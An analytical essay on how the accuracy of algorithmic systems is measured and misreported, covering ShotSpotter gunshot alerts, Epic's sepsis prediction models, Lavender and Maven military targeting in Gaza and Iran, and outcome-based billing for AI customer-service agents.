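Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argued that error reports from customers are no replacement for rigorous testing. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, similarly argues that the company largely skipped the validation tests and error-rate analysis expected of a forensic method. SoundThinking's website has a page headed *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?* The page gives a false alert rate of 0.5%, credited to Edgeworth. That rate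 comes from customers' reports, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tested the system.

### Chicago and New York

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and in 4,556 cases the outcome was a crime that probably involved a gun. Those cases made up 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome, but the inspector general emphasised their share of all the alerts, which was 9.1%.

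The higher figure is probably fairer. The dispatch records contained 8,379 ShotSpotter entries tagged as duplicates, almost the same as the number of alerts without an outcome (8,346). If these are mostly the same records, many of the alerts without an outcome were second alerts about incidents that officers had already dealt with, and shouldn't be counted as failures.

Both percentages only approximate the share of alerts that were gunshots. The inspector general counted arrests for illegally carrying a gun, even if no one had fired it, and all homicides, although about a tenth of homicides in 2020 were not fatal shootings. Officers closed 29,480 alerts as "Other Police Service", a label that could cover a firework or a shooting that left no trace.

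The Chicago records nevertheless make the official false alert rate hard to believe. Edgeworth's rate of 0.36% amounts to about 2,400 false alerts among all customers in three years. Chicago police recorded an outcome other than a gun crime for 37,274 alerts in 17 months. If 7% of those alerts were false, Chicago alone would have exceeded Edgeworth's total for all customers.

In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking replied that the inspector general had audited how the police used ShotSpotter, not how well it worked, and had relied on incomplete data. Both points are fair, since the inspector general had acknowledged the gaps in the data and mainly wanted to know what police responses produced.

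New York's auditors found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in each of the eight months they examined in 2022 and 2023. They picked July 2022 because it was ShotSpotter's worst month that year under the contract's scoring, but it had the highest share of confirmed alerts of the eight, 20%. The two measures can diverge because the contract score depends on missed shootings, not on what officers find after an alert.

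Brad Lander, the comptroller, overstated the result when he announced it. He described the police as "chasing down car backfires", according to ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Spent Thousands of Hours Responding to Unconfirmed Gunshot Detect Alerts*. But for most of the unconfirmed alerts, officers didn't know what had made the noise.

### What a missing shell casing proves

Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive, sent Lander a long rebuttal arguing that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence" (SoundThinking, 2024). He pointed out that revolvers don't eject casings, that casings from a shot fired in a car may stay in the car, and that some criminals pick theirs up because police can trace them. He also wrote that wounded people leave, witnesses refuse to talk, and officers who arrive at night often can't access private cameras.

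This is too strong. If officers find evidence at some real shootings, a search that finds nothing makes a shooting less likely. How much less depends on how often real shootings leave something to find:

- share of alerts that were real = share confirmed ÷ share of real shootings that officers can confirm

For June 2023, when New York officers confirmed 13% of alerts, the formula gives:

| Share of real shootings that officers can confirm | Share of alerts that were real |
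|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 14% | 93% |

The 13% figure is the true precision only if officers never fail to confirm a real shooting, and Clark's examples show that they must sometimes fail. A precision of 97% would require them to fail to confirm more than six in seven real shootings, and it is impossible for that month because officers judged 5% of the alerts unfounded. The true precision is therefore between the two figures, and nobody has measured how often officers in New York can confirm a real shooting.

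Clark attached recordings of alerts that the police had not confirmed, and argued that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots. If so, the true figure is above 13%. But the company chose the recordings, so they can't show how many unconfirmed alerts were real. SoundThinking's reviewers had also already judged the alerts by sound, and a firework that fooled a reviewer might fool a second listener too.

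Clark also argued that a missing 911 call proves little, because 75% to 80% of shootings in New York go unreported. Edgeworth's audit cites a higher estimate, 88%, from a Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter data to count gunfire. If ShotSpotter mistakes a firework for a gunshot and nobody calls 911, this method counts it as an unreported shooting. This incorporation bias means false alerts make ShotSpotter look more necessary.

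Of New York's 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 (27%) had no separate 911 call. That is far below 75%, but probably an underestimate, because a 911 call was one way to confirm an alert.

### Contract decisions in 2025 and 2026

Lander later refused to register another extension of New York's contract, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. His stated reason was that the extension broke the city's purchasing rules, not that the alerts were inaccurate.

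Other cities have judged ShotSpotter by different results. In August 2025 Pittsburgh's controller found that it had helped police reach shootings faster but had not led to a surge in arrests or a significant fall in gun incidents (Burdelski, 2025, *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*). In New York, officers responded to ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than to 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. The police department argued that the real advantage was larger because people hesitate before calling. Speed matters if someone is bleeding, and it doesn't depend on how many alerts are false. But its benefit still depends partly on precision, because a fast response to a false alert helps nobody.

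New Orleans police told the city council in March 2026 that they didn't recommend a long-term ShotSpotter contract, citing their budget and doubts about how much the system added to 911 calls. Hoodline (2026) describes a separate analysis by Innocence & Justice Louisiana, which grouped the pilot's 1,399 alerts into 1,010 incidents and found that 24.3% of the incidents led to a police report. If each report is matched to one alert, about 18% of alerts led to a report, so the rate depends on whether alerts or incidents are counted.

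The share of alerts confirmed in New Bedford, Massachusetts, was also 24%, according to The New Bedford Light's *Only 24% of New Bedford ShotSpotter alerts confirmed as gunshots* (2026). But some of the city's records listed no outcome, and officials withheld some categories of data because staff had filled them in inconsistently.

Detroit's city council extended its ShotSpotter contract, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate*. An academic study of the system's first two years there had found that only 2 of 5,853 alerts led to an arrest. The researchers warned against treating arrests as the main measure of success. They were right, because a detector can correctly report a shooting even if the shooter is gone by the time police arrive.

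A fairer test would compare ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about gunfire in the same streets. Officers answering a 911 call also face missing casings and silent witnesses. If they confirmed 30% of the calls but only 13% of the alerts, Clark's explanations could not easily account for the difference. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* says its researchers couldn't make this comparison in Fayetteville, North Carolina, because they had no comparable outcomes for calls without an alert and no data on whether officers had verified the gunshots.

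### Sepsis by billing code

Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at more than half of American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

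Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign to cases in order to be paid, to decide which of those patients had sepsis. A code doesn't show when the sepsis began, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may not have one. As with the palliative care codes in English hospitals, the result depends on what staff wrote down.

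Researchers usually evaluate sepsis models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Its AUROC was 0.63. The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review.

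One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He explained that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it began, and that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. Epic's figure and Michigan's could therefore both be correct under their own definitions. But Michigan's definition is closer to the model's purpose, because a doctor needs to know whether the patient is becoming ill, not whether the hospital will later bill for sepsis.

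*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combines three studies with a total of 922,754 cases. The pooled AUROC of 0.65 is similar to Michigan's, although results varied widely between hospitals.

### When the doctor's order gives the answer away

Epic's first model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Suppose a patient has a score of 3 at 8:00 a.m., and the hospital's alert threshold is 6. At 9:00 a doctor suspects sepsis, takes blood to test for bacteria, and orders antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the score to 8 at 9:20, which triggers an alert. At 10:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis.

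The doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert, but a conventional evaluation still counts the alert as a successful prediction because it came 40 minutes before the official start of sepsis. Computer scientists call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model is supposed to use to predict it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can show that the organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the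 patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Predictions that counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model, tested on the same patients, looks strong or useless depending on when it must make its predictions. In the last row its precision is 5%, barely above the 4.9% of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert gave doctors practically no information. Kamran and colleagues concluded that the model did not help identify cases before clinicians had recognised them.

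Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patients' histories, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by more, 0.15 compared with 0.09, which suggests that Epic's model relied on the orders, but much of its fall may come from the harder task.

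Using the highest score can also distort the comparison. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and so may have had many more chances to get a high score. That may be why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. If the evaluation includes the whole stay, patients with sepsis have more chances instead, because they stayed in hospital about three times as long as the others.

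A doctor's order is also an imperfect sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. The lactate test was the first order in 47% of sepsis cases, but a doctor may request one for a very ill patient without having sepsis in mind, so an alert soon afterwards could still be useful. Patients often meet the formal criteria for sepsis too late to guide treatment. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. A model that gave a warning four hours before the patient met that definition would still be three hours later than the clinicians' average recommendation.

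### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It used a different statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, and let each hospital adjust the model with data from its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

This time outside researchers largely agreed with the company. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor's first relevant order, the new version's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. The earlier criticism that the model just followed the doctors therefore doesn't hold for this version, at least at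 hospitals that have adjusted it to their own patients.

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Four hours or the whole stay

Anyone evaluating a sepsis model must also decide how soon after an alert sepsis has to develop for the alert to count as correct. If the model flags a patient on Monday and sepsis develops on Thursday, Monday's alert could be right or wrong depending on that limit. A 2026 paper by Lichtner distinguishes three ways to score sepsis models. Researchers can evaluate one prediction made at a fixed time before sepsis begins, the patient's highest score, or every prediction separately.

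Wong and colleagues published results for several of these choices. At each health system they set the alert threshold so that the model would find 60% of the sepsis cases when they scored each visit once. They then kept the threshold and scored every prediction separately, with different deadlines. The results from Oregon show the effect:

| What counted as a correct alert | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
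| One result per visit, sepsis at any later time | 0.85 | 26% |
| Every prediction, sepsis at any later time | 0.79 | 26% |
| Every prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.81 | 4% |
| Every prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.82 | 2% |

Suppose a patient's score rises above the threshold ten hours before sepsis begins and stays there. The model makes a prediction every 15 minutes, or 40 in those ten hours. If a prediction counts as correct whenever sepsis follows, all 40 are correct. If sepsis must begin within four hours of the prediction, only the last 16 are correct, and the other 24 become false alarms.

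Precision fell from 26% to 2% while AUROC rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.82, so a hospital that looked only at AUROC would miss the drop. AUROC measures how well the model ranks moments shortly before sepsis above other moments, and it can stay high when those moments are rare and most alerts are false.

The right deadline depends on what the hospital does with an alert. A nurse who adds a patient to a watchlist can use a warning that covers the whole stay, and at that deadline between one in four and one in eight alerts were correct at the four health systems. To decide whether to start antibiotics now, a doctor needs the four-hour figure, which was between one in 24 and one in 69. Hospitals can reduce interruptions by silencing repeated alerts about the same patient, but Wong and colleagues found that precision stayed low.

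### The cases left out

On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored the new model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

Michigan lost the most cases to the exclusions. The model found 60% of the remaining cases there, but only 42% if the excluded patients count as missed. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the quality of the model's predictions, since no model can give much warning about someone who is already septic on arrival. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a useful alert should include them. Wong and colleagues published the exclusion rates, so readers can calculate both figures.

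The Sepsis-3 definition is also partly circular. A patient counts as a case only if they have signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and researchers infer suspicion from orders for both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats never becomes a case, so the model's failure to flag them doesn't count as a miss. And if an alert persuades a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders can help turn the patient into a case that the model appears to have predicted.

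Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured. They were somewhat reassured that the number of sepsis cases did not change significantly after the switch to the new model. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so the earlier rates may have contained the same bias. The cleanest test would have been to run both versions silently, so that alerts could not influence the doctors. The researchers considered this but did not do it because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

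## Machine-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis models had patients' records, so they could recalculate each score under a different definition. Nobody outside the Israeli and American militaries can do that for the software that recommended targets in Gaza and Iran. The public evidence is mostly testimony from anonymous officers, some totals from a classified Israeli database, and press reports about an American inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by late October 2026.

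### Lavender

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army wanted more targets than its analysts could find by hand. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, described a system that helped supply them. Abraham's sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

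According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers trained the system on data about people the army already regarded as members, and it searched for others who resembled them. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had proposed such a machine in a 2021 book. His examples of useful clues included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

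Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. In the first weeks of the war, the list reached as many as 37,000 people, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*.

### What the 90% measured

At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They concluded that it had marked 90% of them correctly, and the army approved it for extensive use, as Ynet also reports.

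A random sample is a sound way to estimate precision, and few of the institutions in the earlier cases took one. With 300 names, the sampling error would usually be no more than about three percentage points either way. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there even by the army's own definition.

The checkers counted a result as "right" if they judged the person to be affiliated with one of the armed groups. A source Abraham calls B. said that the size of the list kept changing with how officers defined a Hamas operative. When they defined the term broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers, who helped the Hamas government but in B.'s view did not really endanger soldiers. Another source objected that the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

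An invented example separates the effects of the definition and the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80. Of these, 7,000 are fighters, 2,000 are police officers or other employees of the Hamas government, and 1,000 have no connection to Hamas. Another 10,000 people score between 60 and 80, of whom 3,000 are fighters, 4,000 are Hamas government employees, and 3,000 have no connection to Hamas.

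| Threshold | People on the list | Precision if only fighters count | Precision if government employees count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10,000 | 70% | 90% |
| 60 | 20,000 | 50% | 80% |

At the higher threshold, the broad definition raises precision from 70% to 90% without changing any names on the list. Lowering the threshold doubles the list, and the added names are wrong more often. A rate measured on one version of the list therefore doesn't show how accurate a longer version is, and according to B., the army's list had several versions.

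The checkers may also have repeated Lavender's mistakes. If they consulted the same phone records and contacts that had raised a man's score, they would tend to agree with the score, a problem known as incorporation bias. A check against captured membership lists would have been much stronger.

### From a name to a house

Once the army had approved the lists, officers did not have to examine why Lavender had marked someone. They often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to check only that the target was male, according to the passage published by Longreads (2024). The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. The check let through every man Lavender had wrongly marked. It had the same weakness as the rule that American officials reportedly applied to military-age men in drone strikes.

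Other errors arose after Lavender marked a name. It identified people partly by their phones, and B. said a target might have given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", who would then be bombed at home with his family. Common Dreams quotes B. as saying that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Checking whether a name belongs on the list may not reveal that someone else now has the phone.

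The 90% also leaves out everyone else in the building. An officer called A. told +972 Magazine that the army bombed suspects in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option". Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family, according to The Conversation. Officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior operative and more than 100 for a senior commander. The share of combatants among the dead therefore depends on two numbers:

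- combatant share of the dead = share of strikes that kill a combatant ÷ average number of people killed per strike

Suppose each strike kills the marked man and four civilians. If 90% of the marked men are combatants, combatants make up 18% of the dead. If Lavender marked only combatants, the share would be 20%.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff had tried to find out whom each strike killed. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step for junior operatives marked by Lavender to save time, and often did not know whether the target had died. The army therefore lost its best chance to find out whether the 90% figure was still right.

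### The military's denial

The Israeli military denied the central claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist operative. It said information systems are tools that help analysts, who must examine each target independently. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack.

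Part of this disagreement is about words, since a database that combines phone records, contacts and known memberships could also rank people by how suspicious they look. The directives could have required an independent examination, and officers under pressure could still have spent 20 seconds on it. But the denial is harder to reconcile with a 2023 public lecture, also cited by Abraham, in which a Unit 8200 officer described using known members to find similar people, ranking the results and choosing a threshold.

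The account of how the army used Lavender in this war is based on testimony. Several officers described the same practices, so they are unlikely to have invented them, but no published document shows the sample, the checkers' instructions or the threshold. The 90% figure might be a careful estimate or a rounded recollection.

### A database of named fighters

Better evidence about the dead appeared in August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, published totals from a database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. In May 2025 the database listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the two groups' military wings. It recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as "probably dead", 8,900 in all.

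The journalists subtracted the database's count of dead militants from the Gaza Health Ministry's count of about 53,000 deaths at the time, which does not separate civilians from militants. They treated the remaining 83% as civilians, so that figure is their inference and does not appear in the database.

| Militants counted as dead | Where the number comes from | Implied civilian share of 53,000 deaths |
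|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths only | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli think tank, June 2025 | 57% |
| 26,500 | Number needed for one civilian per militant | 50% |

Israeli officials had generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for each militant. The database implies about five.

The calculation counts a dead fighter as a civilian unless the army identified him by name, which is roughly the reverse of the rule attributed to American officials. The journalists' sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database omits unidentified members and people who fought without belonging to either group. If it omitted 4,350 of them, the civilian share would be 75%. The Health Ministry's total is probably also too low, and adding uncounted civilians would raise the share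 again. "At least 83%" is therefore too strong a claim, but the number of dead militants would have to be about three times the database's figure to support a ratio of one civilian to one militant.

The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) cites data from ACLED, an independent organisation that tracks political violence. The data implied that civilians made up about 94% of those killed in the six months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. This also contradicts the official ratios, but it doesn't confirm the 83% figure because it covers a later part of the war.

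### "Promoted to the rank of terrorist"

The army's public count of dead militants fell from 17,000 in August 2024 to 14,000 two months later, and in November Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of nearly 20,000. A running total of deaths can't fall unless someone changes the evidence or the standard for counting. The October drop may have been an honest tightening of the standard, since the army described those 14,000 as killed "with high probability".

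An official security source said that at the start of the war the army had relied on commanders' reports that they had killed, for example, five terrorists. The intelligence database, by contrast, required a person-by-person analysis. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The source said that if the local brigade's reports were correct, the army would have killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in the area. American aircrews over Laos had likewise claimed more trucks than North Vietnam was thought to own.

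Such remarks come from anonymous sources and can't show how often troops misclassified civilians, but more specific reports support them. An officer in a battalion that recorded about 100 dead "terrorists" in Rafah testified that all but two had been unarmed. The army said one division had killed 200 terrorists, but the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* found that only 10 could be verified as Hamas operatives. Both gaps are very large, although an unarmed person wasn't necessarily a civilian, and someone whose membership couldn't be verified may still have belonged to Hamas.

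Commanders also had a reason to report high numbers. Three sources said that Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, sent subordinates a daily "war dashboard" showing the number of operatives killed, as a measure of the army's success. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and one of the few critics to speak under his own name, said that officers lied about how many they had killed because more deaths counted as more success. Brik was generalising from what soldiers had told him, but the behaviour he described is another example of Campbell's law.

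When the journalists first asked about the database, the military did not dispute their findings and described its count as a complex process that cross-referenced many sources. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to rephrase its reply. It called the figures incorrect but gave no others. It did confirm that the database existed.

None of this measures Lavender's accuracy, because the published totals don't show which of the dead Lavender had marked. The army could measure it by comparing Lavender's list with the later one. According to the journalists' sources, the later list came from captured Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents, so it would be a more independent standard than rechecking the same phone data.

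### A school recorded as a base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but a local prosecutor later lowered the toll to 156.

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once belonged to the base. The Washington Post (2026) reported that satellite images show the school had its own entrances by 2016 and a play area by 2017. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, produced the target's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

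The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for combining intelligence and proposing targets, then put the school on a list of sites recommended for attack that day, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to draw up a target list from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

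Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was used with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. It also reported that investigators had examined whether any AI was to blame. The wrong label predated these tools, but software may have made it easier to act on the label without looking at the building.

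Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly prompted users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, which would mean that the military had the correct information but it did not reach the people who chose the targets.

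### What the inquiries have found

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Reuters, 2026) says the mission found recklessness. An outdated record fits both findings, because operators could have aimed at the building without checking that it still belonged to the base.

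The American government has been slower to report. The military had evidence almost at once that the school had been struck, an official told Associated Press (2026), but more than 120 days later the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. Investigators had submitted the findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. An official attributed the delay to years-old failures that needed more examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the stale-label explanation depends largely on unnamed officials, although several news organisations reached it separately and satellite images support it.

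### Stale labels and redefined ones

In Gaza, the dispute is about which people count as militants. There is no such dispute over definitions in Minab, where the database still listed a building as a military base after it had become a primary school.

The two problems need different remedies. A recent satellite photograph would have been enough to correct the Minab entry, but more imagery won't settle whether a Gazan policeman is a legitimate target. The motives can differ too. Broadening the definition of "militant" makes a campaign look more precise, whereas nobody gains from bombing a school by mistake, although officials may have saved time by not rechecking old entries. Outdated records also cause errors in both directions, since a database that still lists an abandoned base may omit a new one.

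Neither problem shows up in a score calculated from the database. Suppose software recommends 1,000 sites, all listed as military, and 50 of them have since become schools, clinics or shops. A tester who compares the recommendations with the database finds 1,000 matches and reports 100% precision, when the true figure is 95%. If the institution redefines shops near a base as military sites and updates the database, the tester also finds a perfect match. New bases missing from the database don't count as misses either, so recall looks too high.

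The hidden error grows with the age of the entries. If 1% of listed sites change to civilian use each year and nobody updates the records, then:

- share of entries that are wrong after *t* years = 1 − 0.99^*t*

After ten years, that is nearly 10%. The true rate for Iran is unknown, but checking a few hundred random entries against current images would give a reasonable estimate.

The Pentagon had tested Maven differently, by measuring whether it could recognise objects in images. Data published in 2024 showed that Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are now old, and even a perfect score would not have saved the school if the system took the building's purpose from the database.

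Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether this helps depends on which sources the AI uses, because a second program that relies on the same outdated entry would only confirm it. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging conflicts for a person to review. That could catch a school recorded as a base, because the map's makers don't rely on the military's records.

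## Resolved tickets and solved tasks in the age of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service often charge for each problem the software solves, so the definition of "solved" affects both the bill and the agent's reported success rate. Des Traynor, a co-founder of the software company Intercom, said of its agent, Fin, that "we're charging when we did the work properly", according to Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026). Fin answers questions from other businesses' customers by chat, email and phone. Those customers often leave without saying whether they got a good answer or gave up, so the seller has to decide how to count them.

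### When silence counts as success

Fin charges a business $0.99 per resolution, which can be confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". It is assumed when the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence is enough to count. If a customer leaves because the answer was frustrating, the business still pays, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

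Some of the other rules protect the business. It pays nothing if Fin only replies to a greeting, or asks the customer to clarify something and gets no reply. It also gets its money back if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But under Intercom's version of the rules, if a customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect some details first, and the customer stops replying without giving them, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. On the same page, Intercom promises not to charge when a customer asks for a person.

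Zendesk, a rival, waits 72 hours to see whether the customer comes back. It then uses a large language model to assess from the conversation whether the AI agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. If the assessment is positive, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Otherwise, it records a "contained resolution", which is free.

The longer wait affects the bill less than it seems to, because Intercom refunds the charge if a customer returns after the wait ends. Neither company's wait accounts for customers who give up on the chat and phone instead. Intercom's refund applies only to the same conversation. Before May 2026, Zendesk's rules treated one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions, according to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*.

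Zendesk's check should catch obviously bad answers, such as a reply about passwords to a question about refunds. It is less likely to catch a plausible but wrong answer, because the model reads only the text of the conversation and the customer has written nothing more. If the AI agent wrote that it had issued a refund, that sentence becomes evidence that it did, which is a form of incorporation bias.

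The two companies have each criticised the other's kind of method. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* argues that a seller whose AI grades its own work has a conflict of interest, especially if the bill depends on the grade. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* objects to platforms that record a resolution after a short silence, whether or not the customer got help. Both criticisms are sound, but the remedy Fin's makers recommend, a customer experience score, also comes from their own AI.

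### A thousand conversations

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. An AI agent answers 1,000 customers. Of these, 300 ask for more help and reach a member of staff, 150 confirm that the answer worked, and 550 do not reply. Of the silent customers, 350 got what they needed and 200 gave up. A checking model passes all 150 confirmed cases, 320 of the 350 silent successes and 80 of the 200 silent failures.

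| What counts as resolved | Conversations | Resolution rate | Bill at $0.99 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed | 150 | 15% | $148.50 |
| Customer got what they needed | 500 | 50% | $495.00 |
| Confirmed, or silent and passed by the checking model | 550 | 55% | $544.50 |
| Confirmed or silent | 700 | 70% | $693.00 |

Counting silence as success raises the rate from 15% to 70% and more than quadruples the bill for the same conversations. Counting only confirmed cases is also wrong, because it leaves out 350 people the agent helped. The checking model comes closest to the true rate, partly because the 30 successes it rejects offset some of the 80 failures it passes.

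Customers can pay more under a stricter definition of a resolution. Zendesk's price starts at around $1.50 per resolution, according to BriefGlance's *Zendesk Bets on AI Workforce with New Pay-for-Resolution Model*. At that price, the 550 verified resolutions would cost $825, which is more than 700 resolutions would cost at Fin's price. These totals exclude subscription fees and free allowances.

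### Zendesk's new formula

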